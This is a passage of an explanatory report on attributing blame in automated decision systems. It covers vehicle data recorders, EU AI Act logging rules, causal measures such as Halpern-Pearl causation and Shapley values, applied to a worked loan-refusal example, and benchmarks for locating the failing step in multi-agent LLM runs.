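| Event | Reasons or details that the recorder stores |
|---|---|
| The system turns on | None |
| The system turns off | The driver used the off control, steered, or used the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel |
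| The system asks the driver to take over | A planned event, such as a motorway exit; an unplanned event, such as roadworks; an unavailable driver; an absent or unbuckled driver; a system failure; braking by the driver; acceleration by the driver; the driver's use of the indicator |
| The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input | None |
| An emergency manoeuvre | Its start and its end |
| A possible or actual crash | A trigger signal to the car's separate crash recorder; involvement in a detected collision |
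| A minimum risk manoeuvre | Its start |
| A severe failure | Whether it affected the lane keeping system or the vehicle |
| A lane change | Its start, its end and any abandonment |
| An intentional lane crossing | Its start and its end |

The recorder can skip the start and end of routine lane changes and crossings unless they occur in the 30 seconds before something more serious, such as a collision. It must also keep the start of a lane change that comes in the five seconds before an override.

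Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second, and a reason if there is one. Investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running. When several entries have the same time, the data must show their order. The manufacturer has to protect the entries against tampering, and investigators must be able to read them after a crash, even if the car has no power.

Suppose a recorder logs a transition demand for an unplanned event at 14:03:05, a deactivation by steering at 14:03:11 and a collision at 14:03:12. The record shows that the driver acted last, taking over about a second before the crash. It can't show whether six seconds' warning was enough, or whether the collision was already unavoidable when the driver took over. Investigators would need the crash recorder and probably the sensor data for that.

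According to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN R157* (2022), a UN working party agreed in September 2022 that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor overall safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. Others could use the data to settle liability, but that wasn't the primary goal.

This recorder can be so simple because the regulation allows for only two drivers and defines the hand-off between them. The loan case has five components, most of which contributed to the result. Control can overlap even in the car, where the driver can override the steering while the system is still active, and the system can suppress the driver's input. The regulation gives these overlaps their own entries, and designers of other hybrid systems could do the same.

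More recent rules extend the idea to other automated vehicles. In June 2025 the UN's vehicle regulations forum endorsed a guidance document on these recorders, UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). It is a reference document and, unlike Regulation 157, does not set conditions for approving a car. At the time, working groups were also discussing how to include the recorder in the UN's coming general regulations on automated driving systems.

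The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on a fixed route. A person on board or at a remote site may confirm a manoeuvre that the system has proposed while the vehicle is stationary, or ask the vehicle to stop safely, but may not drive. Some of these vehicles also have a manual mode, but they can switch modes only at a standstill, so it is easy to tell who was driving at any moment. A recorder built around transition demands would need extra entries to show who requested or approved a manoeuvre, which is harder to determine.

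### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, but not systems that detect financial fraud. Three of the Act's articles deal directly with logs.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list any fields, so a lender could argue that a log complies without the income record's date, even though that date explains the refusal. The one exception is remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by face), where logs must cover at least the start and end of each use, the database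 searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An overseer can therefore learn who checked a match, but not necessarily how they checked it or what they saw.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs under the control of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law requires.

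These duties were due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### When a supplier holds the evidence

The words "under its control" are a limitation because the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that several companies may each hold part of the evidence about one decision. Businesses that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing of the answer. Without version records, it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a contested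 result.

In the loan case, suppose the lender rents its risk model from a software company and buys income data from a supplier. The lender knows its own limit of 0.30 and what its reviewer did. Only the software company knows whether version 7.1 changed over the summer, and only the supplier knows when it received a newer income figure. The applicant has no contract with either company, so she writes to the lender, which has to ask them, and one of them may already have deleted its logs.

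Contracts can close some of this gap. Singh and colleagues note that under EU data protection law, a contract with a company that processes personal data on another's behalf must allow for audits. The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A small lender may still have trouble getting useful terms from a large AI company, and the right to an audit won't help much if the supplier never logged the relevant field.

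A supplier can also send the evidence to the customer as it arises. *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* describes how an organisation can have traces from Anthropic's assistants for office software sent to its own storage. The traces cover each prompt, model call and tool run. The organisation decides how long to keep them, so it does not depend on the supplier's retention period, but the traces still contain only what the supplier chose to record.

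### Privacy and storage costs

OpenTelemetry warns that the prompts and answers in a full record of a decision are likely to contain personal information, are often large, and can be expensive to store or subject to regulation. It therefore recommends not recording this content unless the user asks for it. For production systems with large amounts of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer can then study the timing of each step without having access to the applicant's payslip.

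The default makes sense for finding slow steps, but it works badly for explaining decisions because investigators often need the missing content. A trace without prompts or documents shows that a model answered and how long it took. Before anyone complains, the lender has to decide whether to record more.

Storage cost is a weaker argument against keeping a short structured record. At about 2 kilobytes per decision, the records for a million applications in the loan case would take up about 2 gigabytes, which is trivial for a lender. An AI agent that reads hundreds of pages for each case produces far more data, and the lender might reasonably keep only identifiers for those pages, as long as it can still find the exact version of each one later.

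Regulation 157 shows how to limit a record while keeping it useful. Under the regulation, investigators read the entries from the last 30 seconds before a crash signal alongside the crash data. National law may require leaving out the date, the time and anything that identifies the car's owner or user. The entries then show the time before the crash signal instead of the time of day, so an investigator can still see that the driver took over one second before the impact without learning when the crash happened or whose car it was. The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. Regulators were considering a minimum capacity of 2,500 timestamps, which they estimated would cover about six months of use.

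Six months is also the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs, but it seems short for a loan. The applicant may not discover the stale income record until another lender refuses her a year later. If the lender kept the short record for several years and the full documents for only a few months, it could answer her while holding less of her personal data.

Reviewers also have an interest in privacy. A lender that records how long each file is open can use the figures to rank its staff, and reviewers who know this may leave files open longer without reading them more carefully. The lender could reduce this risk by withholding the timings from managers and using them only when someone challenges a decision.

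## Testing which part changed the outcome

Even a perfect log of the loan case can't show what would have happened if one part had behaved differently. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) points out that several causal models can fit the same observations but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. The lender therefore needs assumptions, experiments or both.

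### The but-for test

Courts have long tested whether A caused B by asking whether B would have happened without A. The lender can apply this test by changing one part at a time and leaving the others alone. For the loan case, we assume that the alternative to the limit of 0.30 is 0.35, and that the reviewer would have followed a proposal to approve.

| Single change | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
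| The income record is correct | The risk is 0.24, the rule proposes approval and no one reviews the file | Approval |
| The limit is 0.35 | The risk is still 0.31, the rule proposes approval and the reviewer agrees | Approval |
| The reviewer overturns the proposal | The risk and the proposal stay the same | Approval |
| The router doesn't send the file to the reviewer | The proposal to refuse takes effect | Refusal |

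The stale record, the limit and the reviewer's confirmation were each necessary for the refusal. The router's hand-off was not necessary, because the lender would have refused her without it.

An engineer can confirm the result about the record by rerunning the software, but the result about the limit depends on the assumption about the reviewer.

Brännström and colleagues modelled a recruitment process with a ranking threshold. The hiring manager's final choice didn't cause the rejection of anyone below the threshold, because no choice at that stage could have got them the job.

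### When two parts would each have been enough

Suppose the lender also refuses to lend to anyone who has been in their job for less than six months, and no reviewer can override this rule. The applicant started her job in June, too recently to qualify. The lender runs this check alongside the original process and refuses the loan if she fails either one. Correcting the income record alone no longer gets her the loan, and neither does dropping the new rule alone, so by the but-for test, no single part caused the refusal.

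Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of actual causation that deals with such cases. Actual causation concerns one particular event, such as this refusal, and not a general tendency, such as stale records leading to refusals. Let X = x be what a part actually did, φ the outcome, and W some of the other parts. In the original version, X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

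1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is a setting w for the parts in W, and an alternative x′ for X, such that (a) φ doesn't happen with W = w and X = x′, and (b) φ does happen with W = w and X = x, even if any of the remaining variables keep their actual values.
3. X = x includes nothing unnecessary. Dropping a match may cause a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing doesn't count as a separate cause.

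If the binding rule didn't refuse the applicant, the lender would approve her with the correct income record and refuse her with the stale one, so the stale record is a cause. The same reasoning works for the limit and the confirmation. If the income record were correct, the binding rule would determine whether the lender approved her, so the rule is a cause too.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later tightened the second condition so that other parts may be held only at the values they actually had. This rules out supposing that the binding rule doesn't refuse her. The stale record is therefore only "part of a cause", and the full cause is the stale record together with the binding rule. The limit and the confirmation each form a similar pair with the binding rule. Halpern's example is a forest fire after both a lightning strike and a dropped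 match. Each is a cause if the fire needed both, but if either was enough, only the two together are a cause.

The modified version is more useful to the applicant because each full cause is a set of things that would all have to change for her to get the loan. If she were told only that the stale record was a cause, she might correct it and be surprised when she was refused again.

### Backup causes

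A backup can mislead her in the same way, and it is harder to find. Suppose the job rule runs last, and only on files the lender would otherwise approve. The reviewer confirmed the refusal, so the rule never ran on her file. With the correct income record, her file would have reached the rule and failed, so by the but-for test the stale record made no difference.

Halpern discusses a standard example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people want to call Suzy's throw the cause. Halpern gets this answer by adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle and holding fixed the fact that it doesn't. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw. In the loan case, the lender can likewise hold fixed the fact that the job rule didn't refuse her. The stale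 record then counts as a cause, and the job rule doesn't.

That is a sensible account of this refusal, but the applicant can't tell from it whether a corrected record will get her the loan. She can't tell from the log either, since it has no entry for a rule that never ran. To find the backup rule, an engineer has to rerun the case with the correct record through to the end.

### Degree of responsibility

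Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, built on the original definition to give each cause a degree of responsibility:

1/(k + 1)

A variable's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. A variable that isn't a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes has responsibility 1, because changing it alone changes the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before changing one vote could change the result, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

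In the original loan case, the outcome depends on the stale record, the limit and the confirmation without any other change, so k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. When the binding rule runs alongside them, it would have to change before the outcome depended on any of the three, so k = 1 and each has responsibility 1/2. The binding rule also has responsibility 1/2, because changing any one of the three would make the outcome depend on it.

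With the job rule as a backup, the stale record's degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical cases we allow. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a responsibility of 1 if we may imagine Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if his perfect aim rules that out. The stale record would get 1 or 1/2 for the same reason.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a single total among the parts. It dates from 1953, when Shapley introduced it as the unique fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, according to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025). Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, use it to score the modules of AI agents, with this formula for part i:

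φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

N is the set of parts, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out part i. |S| and |N| are the numbers of parts in S and N. φᵢ is part i's share and is unrelated to the outcome φ above. In the loan case, v(S) is 1 if the lender refuses when the parts in S behave as they actually did and the others take their alternatives, and 0 if it approves. The last bracket is the difference that part i makes when it joins S.

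The same number comes from counting the orders in which the parts can be switched from their alternatives to their actual behaviour. With every part at its alternative, the system approves. The parts are then switched one at a time, and a part's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which switching it turns approval into refusal.

The three parts in the original case can be switched in six orders. The lender refuses only once all three have switched, so the last one always changes the outcome. Each part comes last in two of the six orders, so its share is 2/6, or 1/3.

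The binding rule, the stale record, the limit and the confirmation can be switched in 24 orders. The binding rule causes the refusal unless it switches last, which happens in six orders, so its share is 18/24, or 3/4. The stale record causes the refusal only when it switches third and the binding rule switches last. That happens in two orders, so its share is 2/24, or 1/12. The limit and the confirmation each have the same share as the stale record.

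| Part | Responsibility, original case | Shapley share, original case | Responsibility with the binding rule | Shapley share with the binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale record | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Limit of 0.30 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Reviewer's confirmation | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Binding rule | – | – | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The measures disagree because responsibility depends only on the smallest number of changes needed to reach a situation in which a part matters. With the binding rule in place, that number is one for every part. The Shapley value accounts for all combinations of parts, and the binding rule is enough to refuse the applicant by itself, while the other three parts are enough only together. Responsibilities also needn't add up to 1. They add up to 3 in the original case and 2 in the extended one, so they can't be read as percentages of the blame.

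Responsibility is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a fault could have mattered. Someone dividing a fixed sum of compensation needs shares that add up to the whole, but that alone doesn't make 3/4 a fair share for the binding rule.

### What counts as a part, and what replaces it

All these results depend on how the system is described. Halpern and Pearl say that a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model, and that closely related models can give opposite answers. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this makes the verdicts somewhat subjective.

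In the original loan case, the Shapley shares for the same refusal depend on which parts we list. If we count the router's hand-off as a fourth part, with no hand-off as its alternative, the shares change from 1/3 each to 5/12 for the stale record, 5/12 for the limit, 1/4 for the confirmation and −1/12 for the hand-off. The hand-off's share is negative because it could only help the applicant, by giving someone a chance to overturn the proposal.

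The lender must also choose what to compare each part with. Raising the limit to 0.35 would have changed the proposal, but raising it to 0.305 wouldn't have. The lender could replace the stale record with a correct one or remove it, but removing it would leave the income figure missing, which might lead to refusal for another reason. The learned model has no obvious alternative, since it scored its input correctly. Some other model might have given her 0.29, but if that is enough to make the learned model a cause of the refusal, almost any model could be a cause of almost any borderline refusal.

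Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice of default model matters. They built agents from four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and ran each module with either a weak default model or the model under test. They tried all 16 combinations, then repeated the work on a robot task with a different default model, and the Shapley values changed. For the reasoning module, 92% of pairs of tested models kept the same order, but for reflection only 58% did, not much better than chance.

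### Correcting one part of a captioning system

In an early experiment, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested the parts of a real image-captioning system by correcting their outputs. The system's detector lists words for what is in the image. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then picks the caption that fits the image best.

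The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one component, fed the corrected version back in, and ran the rest of the program as usual. Other workers rated the captions before and after. The results for 1,000 images were:

| Component with corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

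The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. The complete set of corrections cost only $1,850. Because the reranker acts last, a person doing its job can avoid captions that earlier components got wrong, so the result doesn't show that the reranker made the most mistakes. Engineers also might not have been able to build a reranker that matched the human judgment used in the test.

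Some corrections made captions worse. For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. Under a simple but-for test, the detector's mistake helped, because removing it made the caption worse.

Components can also adapt to one another's faults, so that a later component performs best when the earlier one makes its usual mistakes. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make the models that depend on it perform worse, even after those models are retrained. They showed this in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

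A component's effect can reverse when other parts of the system change. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. Adding a self-review step to a small language model that could already use tools lowered its average score on a question-answering test from 0.233 to 0.193. For a larger model, the same step raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, though only in a single run. In one agent that Yang and colleagues tested on algebra problems, replacing only the planning module with a stronger model lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, while replacing both the planning and action modules raised it to 63.2%.

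These experiments measure how much a component matters on average over many tasks. They can help an engineer decide what to improve, but the component that matters most on average may have had no effect on a particular applicant's case.

### Replaying a single case

To test one decision, an engineer can replay it with one part swapped. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this with AI agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop:

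1. They restore the exact state before a chosen step by repeating every earlier action, and check that each response matches the original one byte for byte.
2. They replace the agent's next action with a different one.
3. The same agent carries on from there without help, and a program checks whether it completes the task. They do this five times.
4. They also replay the original action five times in the same way, as a placebo.
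5. They subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the new one.

The placebo is needed because a language model can respond differently each time. Suppose a lender uses one to read payslips, and replays a refused application five times with a new instruction and five times with the old one. If the new instruction leads to approval in four runs and the old one in three, the gain is only 20 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few runs. The original refusal may also have been chance. Without the runs using the old instruction, the four approvals would look like strong evidence against it. Canale and Soulis reduce this problem by keeping only stable failures, in which the original action leads to success in at most one replay in five.

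More runs reduce the effect of random variation, but they don't correct an error that every replay repeats. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) makes this point about coding agents. In the loan case, if the income supplier has since updated its database, every replay, including the placebo, will fetch the new figure and end in approval. The engineer has to supply the old record from the log.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful replacement also needn't be at the step where things first went wrong. Replacing the reviewer's confirmation would have got the applicant her loan, but the record was stale long before he opened the file.

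Repeating the reviewer's decision is much harder, because he may remember the case and will know that someone is checking his work. The lender could instead give the file to ten other reviewers. That would show how reviewers usually decide such files, but not what this reviewer would have done with a date on his screen.

The engineer must also decide whether to let later parts react to the change. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, they estimated an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. They attributed 45.6% of the override's effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. Holding all later decisions fixed would therefore have given a misleading estimate of that effect.

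### From causes to the people behind them

Some researchers have tried to get from causes to the people who must answer for them. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley values can put the most blame on whoever contributes most to a shared task. They start from a different comparison, between a system in which an AI passes uncertain cases to a person and one in which people decide everything:

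δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(error | a) − P(error | a′)}

Here a is the mixed system, a′ is the human-only one, and P is the probability of a wrong decision. If, for illustration, the mixed system is wrong 6% of the time and the human-only system 4%, δ is 0.02. The researchers then reduce δ to account for the time or money the AI saves.

For a single error, the researchers ask whether people working alone would have made it too. If not, the AI and whoever designed its mechanism for asking for help are responsible. If people would have made the same error, the person is responsible when the AI asked for help, and the AI and the designer are responsible when it didn't. The AI therefore shares responsibility for some errors that asking for help wouldn't have prevented, because they think it should have asked anyway.

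This scheme works badly for the loan case. The router did refer the application to a reviewer, and a person working alone might well have refused the applicant on the same outdated income figure. The scheme would then hold the reviewer responsible, although his screen showed no date for that figure. It also has no way to assign responsibility to the supplier of the income data.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, include everyone who supplies or runs part of the system. They define the causal contribution of a party p as

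κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where ω is the harm, τ is the run that took place, and τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions neutralised but p's role still filled. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example by setting standards, so the shares always add up to 1.

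Suppose the income supplier was late with the new figure. Neutralising either its delay or the lender's choices prevents the refusal, so the supplier and the lender each have a κ of 1. If both could have foreseen the harm and no share is left for institutions, each gets a share of 1/2. The Shapley values for the three parts would instead give the lender 2/3, because it owns both the limit and the review. If the lender could choose how to list the parts, it could cut its share to 1/2 by counting the limit and the review as one.

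Hu and colleagues call κ "a theoretical anchor" and don't claim that anyone can observe it directly. In preliminary experiments, they trained monitors to predict from the early steps of an agent's run whether it would fail, and on four benchmarks the monitors did much better than chance. These results are evidence about the first term, the probability of harm in the run as it stands, but they don't give the second term, which requires knowing how the run would have gone with one party's decisions neutralised.

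Their worked example also relies on judgment where a swap test would be more convincing. In a web-browsing task, the monitor associated badly aimed search queries with a 51% risk of failure. The researchers attributed this risk to the developer of the agent's search skill, who hadn't set limits on what it should retrieve. They didn't rerun the task with those limits to see whether the agent would succeed. Even if it had, someone would still have to decide whether setting them was the developer's job, and *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that provenance can't determine who is accountable for a judgment.

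## How accurately failures are traced to a part

Engineers usually begin by reading the log and guessing which part caused the failure, because rerunning a case with one part swapped takes time and a working copy of the system. Researchers have measured how often such guesses are right, mostly on systems of several AI agents. Each agent is a language model with its own role, such as searching the web or writing code, and counts as one component.

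### The Who&When benchmark

Much of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025. It contains the logs of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. People designed one of these systems, and software assembled the other 126. Three experts read the logs and labelled each failure with one responsible agent and one decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They discussed the cases they were unsure about until they agreed. Each label is therefore a but-for judgement based on people's reading of the logs.

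Language models then tried to reproduce the labels in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the decisive one.
- Binary search: the model picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then halves that part, and so on until one step is left.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent, achieved by reading the whole log at once, and 14.2% for identifying the exact step, achieved by reading the log step by step. The best step accuracy was 25.5% on the automatically assembled systems and 8.8% on the hand-designed one, whose logs are longer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, point out that always naming the last step would have scored 12% on the hand-designed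 system.

### Later methods

Some later methods train a model to trace failures. *AgenTracer* (2026) gets its training labels by replaying failed runs with changes and by planting faults in runs. Its small model beat much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Graph-guided methods work out which steps depended on which earlier ones, then follow those links back from the bad result. GraphTracer (2025) and *DeFA* (2026) both work this way. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how a mistake spreads from step to step. Its method beat the others it was compared with at finding the step at fault in both parts of Who&When, but every method still identified the step much less often than it identified the agent at fault.

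A counterfactual scaffold is a set of instructions for applying the but-for test in words. One from 2025, called Abduct, Act, Predict, has a model infer why an agent acted as it did, propose a correction and guess whether the run would then have succeeded. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead let a model rerun the system from a suspected step. On their benchmark, TraceElephant, this raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The model had the correct answer to the task for both figures. When it didn't, accuracy with reruns was 27.6%, which is probably closer to what an investigator can expect when the right outcome is in dispute.

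Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores on the original Who&When in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. They train a filter on successful runs so that it learns what normal steps look like. Given a failed run, the filter keeps the most unusual fifth of the steps, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. A language model then reads only this selection. The filter improved all six methods they tested. The best of these was CORRECT, which draws on a store of earlier errors.

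In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the decisive step without a language model. Their program learns from labelled failures which words and character strings tend to go with the decisive step, then ranks the steps of a run by the ones they contain. They tested it on TraceElephant and on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a set of 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers keep a run only if the error turns success into failure, so the labels for the decisive step are based on an experiment.

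| Benchmark | Method | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best original methods, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | GPT-5 with a direct prompt | 44.6% | 16.3% |
| Who&When | CDC-MAS, which infers causal links between steps | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Who&When | *AgenTracer* | 63.6% | 32.1% |
| Who&When | CORRECT with the filter from Zhang and colleagues | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | A model that searches the full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
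| TraceElephant | The same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant | Duan and colleagues | – | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro (text runs) | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |

In late 2026, the best methods identify the right component in about seven out of ten natural failures, and the exact step in a third to a half. The program in the last row scored 88.5% on planted errors but only 27.1% on natural ones. It had far fewer natural failures to train on, which could explain part of the drop. But an open language model with no training on either benchmark also fell, from 62.3% to 23.9%, so natural failures are probably inherently harder to trace.

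Planted errors may also leave clues in the text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes small models that were trained on the labels of the ALFAgent dataset and scored at least 99.7%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. They had learned to detect where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When the researchers added more reasoning after that point, the models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. Duan and colleagues' program also had trouble with unfamiliar systems, averaging 55.0% accuracy on agent frameworks it hadn't seen in training. When every run was counted equally, it scored 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% achieved by always naming the last step.

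### What the labels measure

Naagarajan and Streif studied failures by customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. On three sets of these failures, always choosing the last step as the decisive one was correct 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any method they tried. Most of the agents had given up, and under the labelling convention, the decisive step in such a failure is the point where the agent stops. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, they found a step that made success impossible in only 66 (11.1%), and in the rest the agent could still have finished the job.

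A language model that read these logs tended to pick an earlier mistake, and so scored badly. After the researchers told one model about the convention, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. Its earlier score had understated how well it read the logs, because it was using a different definition of "decisive".

The choice of definition would matter in the loan case too. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is the retrieval of the stale income record, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have got the applicant her loan. Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. They would presumably name the reviewer, at least if checking the income record was part of his job. The same answer from a tracer could therefore be scored as correct on one benchmark and wrong on the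 other.

Accuracy also depends on what the log contains. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, nobody could reliably identify the cause from the log, because it records what each agent wrote but not what the agent received. When they removed the inputs and the system description from their own logs, accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%. Accuracy in identifying the component fell less, from 66% to 54%. An investigator can often guess the component from its role, but needs to know what input the component received to find the step.

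### When several answers are defensible

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) challenged the assumption that each failure has only one correct attribution. The researchers collected 289 logs from 121 configurations of multi-agent systems and hired three experts after interviews and a trial task. Each expert read every log independently and could mark any number of steps as having led to the failure. For each marked step, the expert wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

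Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how to do the task. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so blames the step where they wrote code, while another thinks starting with code was fine.

These figures probably overstate how far experts disagree about the main cause. Annotators who can mark as many steps as they like will include minor ones, so they may agree on the worst mistake and differ on the rest. Chen and colleagues got better agreement by giving annotators a shared rule and asking for a single answer. Agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But annotators who share a rule can agree even if the rule is wrong.

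In and colleagues also changed the scoring. They ran each language model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. A perfect match scores 1, and the steps that the most experts marked get the most weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed system, compared with 0.13 for random guessing, and 0.79 on the automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.31 for guessing. They conclude that the low scores on Who&When came from the benchmark, not from weak models.

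That goes a bit far, since a ranking score of 0.44 can't be compared with a step accuracy of 14.2%, and 0.44 still leaves a lot of room for error. But the challenge does change how to read the earlier scores. A competent engineer would defend some of the answers that Who&When counts as wrong, so the scores understate how useful the methods are. However, a method can also gain accuracy by learning the habits of the people who wrote the labels.

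People's accuracy is harder to measure, because their answers are usually the standard for measuring accuracy. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) includes a small check of whether an agent's chance of success drops at the step someone has named. Two annotators agreed exactly on 15 of 30 failed runs. Among the steps tested, the chance of success didn't drop at 5 of the 10 named by people or at 9 of the 12 named by a model.

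### AskALCF, a working system

AskALCF is a support assistant at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the supercomputers Polaris and Aurora for outside users. Users ask it things like how to log in or submit a job. It retrieves passages from the facility's documentation, and a language model writes the answer. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system that examines each logged answer and sends the bad ones to the team that can fix the cause.

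There are five possible causes: missing knowledge, retrieval, the prompt (the model's standing instructions), the model itself, and the tools. An answer can also be "no failure" or "unknown". An ordered list of 28 rules makes the first assignment, and the first rule that matches decides. The order is roughly this:

1. The rules look for a broken tool or service.
2. They check the answer against fixed policies. An answer about the wrong facility, for example, counts as a prompt failure.
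3. They check whether the retrieved passages were enough to answer the question. If not, a wider search looks for the information anywhere in the documentation. If it is there, the failure belongs to retrieval. If it isn't, the cause is missing knowledge.
4. Only if the passages were enough do the rules consider the quality of the answer. An invented file path or a contradiction of the passages counts against the model.

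The order matters because a failed retrieval usually produces a bad answer too. Checking the answer first would attribute many retrieval failures to the model. For the same reason, the test in step 3 does not use the answer.

A language model then audits the assignment and can search the documentation for evidence that the rules lacked. It may overturn assignments made by only seven kinds of rule, whose evidence it can check itself. Its other objections are recorded for a person to review. The rules and the auditor disagreed on 354 of 2,169 answers (16.3%). The rules assigned the fault to the system's model in 159 answers, and the auditor did so in 85.

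To test the system, three scientists labelled answers and a fourth resolved their disagreements, which produced 150 usable labels. About two thirds of the answers had only one expert's label. The system agreed with the experts on 108 of the 150 answers at first, and on 123 after the team revised the system's rules and instructions. On the 52 answers that the team kept out of the revision, agreement rose from 35 to 40 (77%). This is weak evidence of improvement, because an edit that didn't change the meaning of the instructions changed 9 of 171 assignments in one run and 11 in another.

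Over the same period, the share of answers with an "unknown" cause fell from 41.4% to 14.2% of 2,174, mostly because the retrieval test now returns a verdict in cases where it had returned none. The system now assigns a cause to more answers, but only the 150 labels show how often that cause is correct.

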